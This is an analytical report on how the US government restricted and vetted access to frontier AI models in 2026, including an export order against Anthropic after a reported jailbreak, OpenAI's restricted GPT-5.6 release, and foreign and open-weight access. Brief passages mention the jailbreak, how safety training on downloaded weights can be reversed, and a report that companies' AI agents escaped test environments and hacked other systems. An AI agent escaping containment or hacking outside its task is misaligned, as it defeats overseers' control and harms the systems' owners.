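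Some of what officials did and said in June supports the suspicion. Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities. When officials and people close to them complained to Axios, it was often about Anthropic's manners. One official said that the company "screwed us", and a source suggested that an "attitude fix" might be enough. Officials also disliked that Anthropic had brought in a security expert whom they saw as a "radical Democrat", though the expert's politics have no bearing on whether a jailbreak is dangerous.

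There is also good evidence of a real security concern. Amazon raised the alarm even though hurting Anthropic could cost it billions of dollars. Officials were already worried about who could use Mythos. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the government had approved 111 further organisations for Project Glasswing and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. News accounts identified it as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off the telecoms company when asked.

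The Post also reported that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. This makes it less likely that the order was purely the result of a grudge, but it also suggests that the jailbreak may have triggered the order without being the main reason for it.

The White House and Sacks deny that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute. An official said the administration had singled out Anthropic because no other model had reached Mythos's level. Two weeks later the administration asked OpenAI, which had a contract with the Pentagon, to limit the release of GPT-5.6. If officials had only wanted to hurt Anthropic, they would also have had little reason to lift the order after 18 days.

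Most likely, a genuine worry started the process and bad relations made officials quicker to use their harshest tool. Lin's ruling makes it reasonable to suspect retaliation, but it was about the Pentagon's measures and does not show why Lutnick acted. Officials could have reduced the suspicion by publishing their reasons.

### The case for an emergency power

A government still needs some way to stop a dangerous model quickly. A company that has just launched its best product has a strong incentive to believe that a flaw is minor, and may play it down even when its engineers are worried. If the company is wrong, most of the harm falls on others, such as customers of a bank that attackers break into. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident". The public evidence doesn't prove that, but the next company might be overconfident.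 Officials may also have intelligence about attackers that they cannot share with the company in time.

Weak evidence can justify a short suspension. Suppose, using invented figures, that officials see a 5% chance that a jailbreak is serious, that a serious one would cause $1bn of damage a day, and that switching the model off costs its users $20m a day. The expected damage is $50m a day, so they should switch it off. If tests then show that attackers could do 90% of the same damage with other models, the suspension prevents only $5m of expected damage a day, less than it costs users, and should end. Officials who suspend a model on weak evidence must therefore keep testing, and checking what attackers could do with other models matters as much as assessing the jailbreak.

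Anthropic does not dispute that the government should have such a power. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models* reports that Amodei published an essay on 10 June, two days before Lutnick's letter, saying that officials should be able to "block or deter deployment" of models that present unacceptable risks. Qualified outsiders would have to test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. According to The Decoder, a government agency could then block or withdraw a model, under a system similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's inspection of aircraft before they fly. Amodei also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

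After the order, Anthropic said it still wanted the government to have this power, but under a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Asking for a rule is consistent with objecting to an order made without one. But tests before release would not have prevented this dispute, because Amazon reported its jailbreak two days after the launch, when Fable had already been through thousands of hours of testing. A law would therefore also need a procedure for problems found after release. One option is to let officials suspend a model at once but have the order expire after ten days unless they show a judge their evidence, in private if it is secret. In Anthropic's case, the deadline for showing that evidence would have been 22 June, the day before Legion sued.

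Congress might prefer to give the decision to an independent agency, but that became harder in late June, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss the heads of such agencies at will, except at the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz thinks the ruling makes it much harder to regulate AI without the regulation becoming a partisan weapon. A company that has quarrelled with the president would be safer if a judge made the decision, because the president cannot dismiss judges.

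## GPT-5.6 and the government's list of trusted partners

On 26 June 2026, while Anthropic's Fable was still offline, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to about 20 customers instead of the public. Two White House offices, that of National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked for this because of security concerns. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

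OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restricted release "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) adds that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month. The company knew it might have to release GPT-5.6 in stages, but had not expected to need government approval for each customer.

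Officials had reason to look closely at GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models. It scored 73.5% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting flawed code, from reaching the code to running arbitrary commands. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public, scored 74.2%, and GPT-5.5 scored 47.9%. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports these scores and notes that the company reduced the safeguards for its cybersecurity tests, so an ordinary user would get less help. OpenAI rated Sol below "Critical" on its scale of hacking ability. The model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack by itself.

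OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of government process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from businesses, security teams and partners abroad. The company had agreed to the process as the best route to a wide release within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a process for future models.

### Did the government approve the customers?

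OpenAI described the first users as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Taken literally, this means OpenAI chose its customers and told officials who they were. But Axios reported that the government had approved the companies taking part. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press story, said the same and noted that OpenAI had not named any of the companies.

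Altman's words are closer to the news reports than to his company's statement. He told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). He also wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (teiss, *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6*).

If officials only received a list of names, OpenAI made the decision. If they could remove names, they had a veto, and if they could also add names, they were choosing the customers. Altman had a motive to blame the government for a delay that annoyed his customers. But the records that the White House withheld in October include emails telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model. Together with the memo, these emails make a veto likely. It is less clear whether officials also added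 names.

### What happened during the preview

OpenAI announced on 7 July that it would release GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, and began expanding the preview worldwide. The News International's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 goes public Thursday after US standoff* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had cleared the model. The public launch came 13 days after the restricted launch. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, called GPT-5.6 the first leading American model to go through a government access process.

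Two White House offices had requested the restriction, and a different department reportedly ended it. Three other agencies were designing the tests under the June executive order. A company that wanted to contest the restriction would have struggled to tell which of them to approach.

OpenAI said that its partners helped it test and strengthen the safeguards during the preview. It warned them that the safeguards on their access might block legitimate work. Members of Project Glasswing, by contrast, got a model that did not block their requests. About 20 respectable customers can show a company where its filters are too strict, but they are less likely to find jailbreaks. OpenAI looked for those with hired experts and about 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

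The released safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. OpenAI did not say how much of the improvement came from the 13 days, or what officials tested in that time, so it is hard to judge what the public gained from the wait.

### The clearinghouse for software flaws

On 14 July the White House opened GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse the June order had called for. It addresses a problem Glasswing had run into: AI finds flaws faster than people can check and repair them. Several organisations may also scan the same program and send its maintainers the same report.

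Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* says that, under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates scanning so that organisations do not duplicate work, checks that flaws are real, decides which repairs are most urgent, and helps distribute the patches. The Treasury Secretary works on the clearinghouse with the National Cyber Director, the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security, and the heads of the NSA and CISA.

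Open-source software providers also take part in the clearinghouse, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. In its announcement, the White House (2026) also mentions critical infrastructure companies, without naming any, and says the clearinghouse had already begun to receive and rank flaws.

Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) reports that it was unclear at the launch how companies would join GOLD EAGLE or how the government would protect the sensitive information they handed over. A cybersecurity lawyer warns in Pape's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (2026) that a bank that reports its own security flaws might expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. Consumer Finance Monitor adds that bank regulators may mention GOLD EAGLE in future guidance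 on handling flaws. Banks could then feel obliged to join, although the order calls the programme voluntary.

### Who chose the partners after July?

Three days after the clearinghouse opened, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun dictating which organisations could use the newest models. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of the story, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those choices through Glasswing and Daybreak. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Constantin (2026) wrote that both partner lists now needed government approval and that the change came through GOLD EAGLE. The White House's announcement describes only work on flaws and patches, not control over who may use a model.

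A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves releases. The official said that companies meet government experts voluntarily and decide the timing and scope of a release themselves, according to ifeng's *美媒：特朗普政府加强AI模型发布管控，科技巨头话语权遭削弱* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's report. This may accurately describe the law, because the June order gives officials no power to block a launch, but it is harder to reconcile with the withheld emails or Altman's memo.

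The denial also leaves excluded companies with nobody to complain to. OpenAI could tell a security firm that it had followed the government's wishes, the White House could say that OpenAI had made the decision, and neither would have to give the firm a reason.

Companies still wanted to be on the list. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called trusted-partner membership perhaps one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America", and reported that people outside the administration did not understand how the programme worked.

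In September, the government was still asking to see new models first. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relays a report that officials wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared new models with partners, and Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) describes the same request. In December, Anthropic was still working with the government to review each organisation that applied for its highest tier of Mythos access.

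Other releases in those months, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber and its delayed GPT-6 Astra, looked more like the company's own decisions. Government review continued after GPT-5.6, but these cases do not show whether officials again approved the first customers of a general-purpose model one by one.

### From voluntary steps to a licence

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, thinks the government has created a licensing system without a law. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licence, though no single one does. Like a licensing agency, the administration sets the standards that models must meet and decides who may use them early and when the public may have them.

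Conner says companies go along with this because of the export order against Anthropic, which he calls an implicit threat to every later model. OpenAI received its request about two weeks after Anthropic had to switch off two models. Such a threat can work even if officials never mention it and would probably not carry it out. As an invented example, if a short delay costs a company $40m and a forced shutdown would cost it $800m, the company should accept the delay when it thinks refusing carries more than a 5% chance of a shutdown.

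OpenAI's stated reason for agreeing, that a limited preview was the best path to a wide release, fits this account. The company presumably thought that refusing would put the wide release at risk. However, OpenAI had started showing GPT-5.6 to officials in late May, before the export order, so fear of a similar order cannot explain all of its cooperation.

People with different politics have reached similar conclusions. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the June order the start of an involuntary preapproval system and cited the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to the Biden administration, described an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" to Politico, as quoted by PYMNTS. He blamed officials who had dismissed the risks earlier and so had not hired the experts they now needed.

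An informal system can be harder for companies to challenge than the mandatory licensing that the June order disclaims. An essay in Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have required permits for new models without a statute, and that courts would quickly have stopped any attempt. But when a company agrees to an informal request, there may be no order for a court to strike down.

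Conner gives two hypothetical examples of the danger. The administration could secretly accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner and reject the Democratic National Committee, which would give one party better tools before an election. Or the president could hold back one company's model and approve a rival's, perhaps one his family had invested in. There is no public evidence that either has happened.

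The election example is plausible because both parties have a good claim to early access. Russian hackers broke into the Democratic National Committee's computers before the 2016 election, and any campaign needs to protect its email and donor records. An official could therefore admit only one party and defend that decision on security grounds. The favouritism would show only if someone compared the two decisions, which outsiders can't do while the list and its criteria are secret.

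Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model, and that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, but only if the government has to disclose them, courts can review them and Congress can overrule them.

### The case for a short staged release

The administration says it is making AI more secure without stifling innovation. According to Fortune (2026), the government limited access to keep advanced hacking abilities from criminals and hostile states. Keeping those abilities from attackers for even two weeks has some value if defenders use the time to fix their systems.

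AI companies had accepted this reasoning before the government asked them to. CNN's Gold notes that some had already held back their most advanced models so that important partners could patch flaws first. Glasswing members started without waiting for official permission. GPT-5.6 reached the public quickly compared with Mythos Preview, which never had a general release, and 13 days is a short delay for catching a serious problem.

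But most of the objections are about how the government restricted the model, so the shortness of the delay does not address them. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained of "just appointees in Washington deciding who's in and who's out". Officials could have kept the same 13-day delay and, without revealing how to attack anything, published the criteria for choosing partners, a deadline for ending the restriction, and the name of an office that would hear complaints.

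The delay was short partly because OpenAI pressed for a wide release and officials supported its plan. A company on worse terms with the White House could wait longer, since the June order does not limit the partners' head start.

### What the senators asked

In a letter dated 3 August, five Democratic senators put nine questions to six senior officials (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They asked which laws the administration was relying on to restrict models, how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, and whether they would treat companies with similar models alike. They also asked about standards, responsible agencies and appeals.

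The senators also asked about any changes to a model that officials had requested, formally or informally, while raising the prospect of export controls. They wanted to know the legal basis for such requests and how the government records them. A written record would let a court or a later Congress see whether a company had really made the changes voluntarily, which is central to the licensing dispute.

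The senators supported quick action against real dangers, but warned that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the order against Anthropic, and that the company that OpenAI's agents had broken into needed a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused to help. Neither example is strong evidence about government secrecy, since share prices move for many reasons and the models' safeguards were what hindered the investigation.

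The letter requested an unclassified reply within 30 days. Whatever they told the senators, the officials had not published the framework by 13 October. On that date, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

### What a partner gains

Even a company that has nothing to do with security can cut its costs or offer a better product if it gets a better model two weeks before its rivals. On OpenAI's launch page, a co-founder of Lovable, which sells an app-building tool, says that GPT-5.6 completed long tasks with about 25% fewer steps than the previous model. OpenAI does not say whether Lovable was among the first 20 customers.

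One 13-day head start will rarely decide a market, but if a company releases four major models a year, a permanent partner would be ahead of its competitors for 52 days, or about a seventh of the year. The partner could also tell customers that the government trusts it. A security vendor would gain the most, because its customers are buying protection against attackers who may soon have the same model.

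One partner can have many roles, as Amazon does. It invests in Anthropic, belongs to Glasswing, and reported the jailbreak that led officials to shut Fable down. Two weeks later, its cloud service, Bedrock, was one way for customers to reach GPT-5.6. Amazon was also helping Anthropic draft its scale for rating jailbreaks. There is no public evidence that Amazon acted improperly, but a company in this position could profit from the advice it gives about a rival, a customer or a new safety rule.

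Partners should still be able to nominate organisations and advise on which kinds of software matter most. A bank, for example, can identify the small supplier whose software runs its payments, which OpenAI and the Treasury may not have heard of. Partners should not vote on individual applicants or see a competitor's application. If a partner has evidence that an applicant is unsafe, the official who decides should let the applicant respond. The official should also publish the names of those admitted once the model is available to everyone.

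## Countries that depend on American models

Hospitals in Leeds, Lyon and Ohio run much the same operating systems and browsers, so a flaw that an American model finds in that software exposes all of them. But American companies and officials decide who can use the model. Other governments have to ask those companies or officials for access, and have no treaty right to it.

Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank (ECB) began asking for access to Mythos in the spring of 2026. According to The Next Web, they had learned that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use every day, but no European institution could see the findings. On 21 April, Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, said that all relevant institutions should have such technology "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted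 on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026).

Much of the benefit of Project Glasswing reaches other countries. When Microsoft repairs Windows, customers everywhere get the patch, so a foreign hospital gains without using Mythos. But a Windows patch does not fix software that only one country uses, such as a national payment system. The operator of that system has to scan the code itself or find a partner willing to do it. Once any patch is released, attackers can also compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not installed the patch. A bank that hears about the flaw in advance can be ready to install the patch on the day it comes out.

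Foreign governments have mostly wanted access to a model either to test how dangerous it is before its release or to use it to defend their own systems. A country can get access for one purpose without the other.

### Britain tests models while its banks wait

Since Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, leading companies have voluntarily let it test their models before release. The institute published its results for Mythos Preview in April 2026. That month, the British government was also in talks with Anthropic about supervised early access to the model for British firms, especially in finance, according to Crowdfund Insider's *UK Government in Discussions with Anthropic for Limited Access to Claude Mythos* (2026). On 21 April, one source expected European banks to have the model within days, and another thought it might take weeks, according to The Star's *Anthropic plans to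 provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026).

Rees, an AI adviser to the British government, told Reuters that very few banks in Britain had Mythos, and that most of those were the British operations of American lenders. Big British banks still had no date for getting access. Two banks in London with the same customers and the same regulator could therefore have different access because one had an American parent.

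The institute's own access became less certain on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute beforehand, although comparable American organisations had it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times as reporting that this had never happened with a major model. Stan notes that Anthropic did not explain the decision, but that the company said in its launch announcement that only some American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to admit others.

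On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the UK's AI institute until the US government had tested them. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days earlier, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, interprets the request as covering these models. An American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". Yet the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release at the start of September. Perhaps American officials had finished testing Astra first, or perhaps the policy was newer than the official suggested.

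On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). In December the institute published results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so it was evidently receiving Anthropic's strongest models again. The administration has not publicly explained the reversal.

Commentators disagreed about what Britain should learn from this. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer "has no teeth" and called for mandatory testing. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company could then launch in America first and bring the model to Britain later. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, thought that no serious British strategy could rely on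 the institute for more than another two years. McBride said that American officials see their country's lead in AI as a security asset, and that giving foreign testers early access can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

Americans would also lose something if the institute were shut out. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that it has more capacity overall than CAISI, its American counterpart. The institute also kept publishing in a year when American officials reportedly told CAISI to stop.

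### Europe's five-month wait for Mythos

In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, asking that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, get access to Mythos. Anthropic declined a parliamentary committee's invitation to a public hearing, citing short notice. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports both.

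After meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, Anthropic offered to let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join Project Glasswing. ENISA would be the first EU body to join, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explains that the EU first had to set up safeguards for using Mythos. The two sides also spent months negotiating what ENISA could do with it. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA may use it only for defence and did not get version 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier.

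| Model and launch date | UK AI Security Institute | ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April | Published test results in April | No access by early June |
| Claude Mythos 5, 9 June | Tested safeguards before launch | Access confirmed on 10 September |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September | No access before launch | No access as of 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Tested before public release | Access within about a week |

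ENISA got access 101 days after the news of Anthropic's offer. The American export order of 12 June, which barred foreign nationals from Mythos, explains only part of that delay, because it was in force for 18 of those days. When the order ended, Anthropic said it was still working with the US government on readmitting international partners, so foreign members of Glasswing were still waiting for American agreement. The EU's own preparations also took time, and nobody has published enough to show how much of the delay was due to each.

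Startmag's *Why European banks fear Claude Mythos from Anthropic* reports that Japan obtained access while Europe was still excluded, so foreign countries were not all treated alike. OpenAI, working under the same US government, gave ENISA its strongest model at about the same time as the public got it.

European banks had to prepare for attacks using models that most of them could not try. Canepa reports in *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences* that on 7 July the ECB gave euro-area banks four months to draw up plans against AI-enabled attacks, a stricter line than the American and British central banks took.

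### What the AI Act lets the Commission demand

The EU has a legal power over AI companies that Britain lacks. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm in the EU. The law firm CMS explains in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that models qualify mainly by how much computation was used to train them, though the European Commission can add others. CMS sees little doubt that Mythos qualifies.

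Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. According to its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it can request information about a model, request access to evaluate it, and require the company to reduce risks. If the company does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the European market.

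*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the European Commission's powers under the AI Act with the American executive order. Both let officials examine a model, but Articles 91 and 92 of the Act publicly set out what the Commission may ask for, whereas the American threshold is classified.

None of this obliges a company to supply a model to anyone who wants it. The Commission's experts can examine Mythos for dangers, but a Spanish power company cannot use the Act to demand access to it. The heaviest penalty would take the model off the European market, which would make matters worse for that company. If Anthropic offers a model only to American organisations, the model may not be on the European market at all, leaving the Commission little to restrict.

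ENISA, a cybersecurity agency, got Mythos through a voluntary agreement with Anthropic, so it did not use these powers either. The Commission's AI Office enforces the Act. The powers may have helped, because they came into force five weeks before ENISA got access and the Commission had said it would seek access to models if necessary. The Next Web points out that the Commission has not said whether pressure produced the agreement. But the AI Office began enforcement with only 36 people, and RUSI reports that companies are reluctant to let it see their models because it is a regulator.

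The Act may soon get a harder test. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had already asked them how they contain and test models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), though some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research of this kind. The reported investigations are about containment, so even a complete victory for the Commission would not give European banks access to Mythos.

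The Commission is relying on persuasion to secure access. In its action plan, it complains that "provider-specific and often non-European decisions" increasingly govern who gets these models, often by unpublished criteria. By the end of 2026 it plans to issue a "Blueprint" describing which European organisations should qualify and what security they need. The Blueprint should also set out what the EU will do if a company or a foreign government cuts off access. The Commission will also look into buying access jointly with member states, which could give small countries more bargaining power. But the Blueprint will put no new duties on companies, and The Record notes that the whole plan has no legal force.

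### Countries outside the G7

Countries outside the G7, a group of large rich democracies, have less to bargain with. The United Arab Emirates is on Anthropic's list of supported countries, so customers there could buy Fable 5.1, the public version, when it came out in September. tbreak reports that they could not get Mythos 5.1, which was then available only to American organisations. It is not publicly known whether the Emirati government asked for more access. An Emirati bank could use the public model for ordinary work, but its filters would block some of the security work that American banks were doing with Mythos.

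A foreign grid operator that wants to run attack tests on its own control systems needs the top tier of Anthropic's verification programme, which the US government helps to vet. The operator's own government has no formal role in the decision. Foreign companies can also lose access, as South Korea's SK Telecom reportedly did when American officials objected to its place in Project Glasswing.

Some countries are reducing their dependence. RUSI mentions Latam-GPT, a regional model that Chile's president announced in February, and Singapore's national programme, which builds on the Chinese model family Qwen. The Stimson Center expects more countries to turn to Chinese models if they think the United States might withhold its own. A weaker model that nobody can switch off may suit a government ministry, but it will miss some of the flaws that an attacker with a stronger model can find.

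### A tool of foreign policy, or a precaution against theft?

RUSI argues that American officials have moved decisions about access out of open politics and into national security, where a few people make them on terms that nobody else can see. The June order showed that users in allied countries can lose access to a model overnight.

No public evidence shows that the United States has used access as an instrument of foreign policy, by granting or withholding a model to get something from another government. Such a bargain is easy to imagine, since American officials already treat European technology rules as a trade issue. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested that Britain might get software earlier if it censored less, but he was not speaking for the government. The reason officials gave in September was to secure American systems first. That policy still favors Americans, and it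 leaves foreigners running the same software exposed for longer.

American officials can reply that each added country brings more staff, contractors and networks through which someone could steal access. In June they suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. They also find it harder to vet a foreign company's employees, or to prosecute them if they sell a password.

This is a good reason to examine each applicant, but not to exclude whole countries, because a careless contractor is a risk in any country. The outsiders who used Mythos in April got in through one of Anthropic's suppliers.

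A government deciding alone will also tend to refuse too often, even if it judges the risk of theft correctly. Suppose a foreign grid operator has a 1% chance of leaking the model, a leak would cause $500m of harm worldwide, and letting the operator scan its software would prevent $20m of expected damage. The expected harm from a leak is $5m, so giving the operator access would leave the world $15m better off on average. But if 40% of the harm and only 5% of the benefit would fall on Americans, an official who counts only Americans would weigh $2m of expected harm against $1m of benefit and refuse. The figures are invented, but the pattern will be common, because a foreign grid mostly serves foreigners while a leaked model can be used to attack anyone.

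### Proposals for deciding together

A modest option is for AI companies to brief foreign regulators about a model without giving them access to it. In May Anthropic reportedly agreed to brief Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, who also chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators. Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) says the briefings would cover the threats that Mythos poses to banks. Such briefings carry little risk that the model will be stolen. A regulator in a country without access could learn from them what to prepare for, but not which flaws its own banks have.

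Political leaders have achieved less on access. European leaders met Trump and Anthropic's Dario Amodei at the G7 summit in France while the June export order was in force, but RUSI reports that they did not discuss the order.

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Outside testers need access to the models, but the reported terms don't specify which countries' testers would get it. The United States did not sign, so the promise does little to protect a foreign tester's access if American officials ask a company to hold a model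 back, as they did in September.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies, to seek a broader agreement called the "Manchester Compact". The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), lists human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, but not a right for other countries to use restricted models to defend themselves. The independent checks could help the AI Security Institute keep its early access if the American government agrees to them.

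RUSI proposes common standards for who gets access, when and how, and argues that these would help the companies too. A company negotiating alone with its own government has little ground for refusing a request to drop foreign partners, but it could cite a standard that other companies and governments had accepted. The standard could require a company to give notice before cutting off a foreign hospital or bank, except in an emergency, and to explain its reason in writing afterwards.

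In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner under the June executive order. The US government could clarify this publicly without waiting for a summit, so that allied governments would know whether to apply or plan to manage without that status.

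## Open-weight models that anyone can download

Banks and criminals without access to Mythos can download a Chinese model instead. On 4 November 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can now run and alter. Users did not have to show a passport or describe their work, and Moonshot cannot take their copies back.

### Why nobody can recall a published model

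A company can monitor use, ban users or withdraw a model only while it controls the computers that run the model, so these measures stop working once people have their own copies and can share them. Downloaded copies keep the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can often reverse that training easily, according to the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

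Publishing a model's weights settles all later decisions about access. Anyone can use the model, and nobody can enforce conditions, monitor use or cut off a user. If a government learns a month later that the model is more dangerous than its developer thought, it can no longer restrict access.

Companies that run open models for paying customers could still control some access to them. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the file would take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Many users will therefore rent access from a hosting company, which could vet and monitor them. But in October, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to build attacks on the Firefox browser. They described the work as a security exercise, and no provider's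 safeguards stopped them (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). Hosting companies will also matter less as small models improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the best models within a year.

Honest users benefit from this permanence too. A security tester who lacks the certificates for Anthropic's programme can use GLM-5.3 without asking anyone. The tester can keep a client's code off an AI company's servers, and no export order can cut off access to the model overnight.

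### How far behind are the open models?

GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability in October. Its score matched that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In July, the AI Security Institute had estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute compared models' success on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated network attacks like the one it had used to test Mythos.

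*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that in December the best open-weight model was only about three months behind publicly available closed models. Raschka took the model's score on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached it. The open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

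The two figures differ mainly because one measures hacking and the other measures general ability. Epoch AI's own estimates show the same pattern. In May, it put the average gap in general ability at four months. Kimi K3 is an extreme example. By Raschka's method, it was 95 days behind at its release, but it scored 32.2% on a hacking assessment on which top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

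Some open-weight models lag less in hacking than in overall ability. CAISI, the US testing centre, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was similar overall to an American model from December 2025, but similar at hacking to one from February 2026. A model's hacking ability depends partly on what its developer chooses to train. Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practise finding flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), while Moonshot says it deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits.

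The result also depends on the dates used. Raschka's gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out, and it grew to 93 over the next 29 days because no better open model appeared. Similarly, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Epoch's estimate as comparing models available in October with those from six to seven months earlier, although GLM-5.3 had come out in August.

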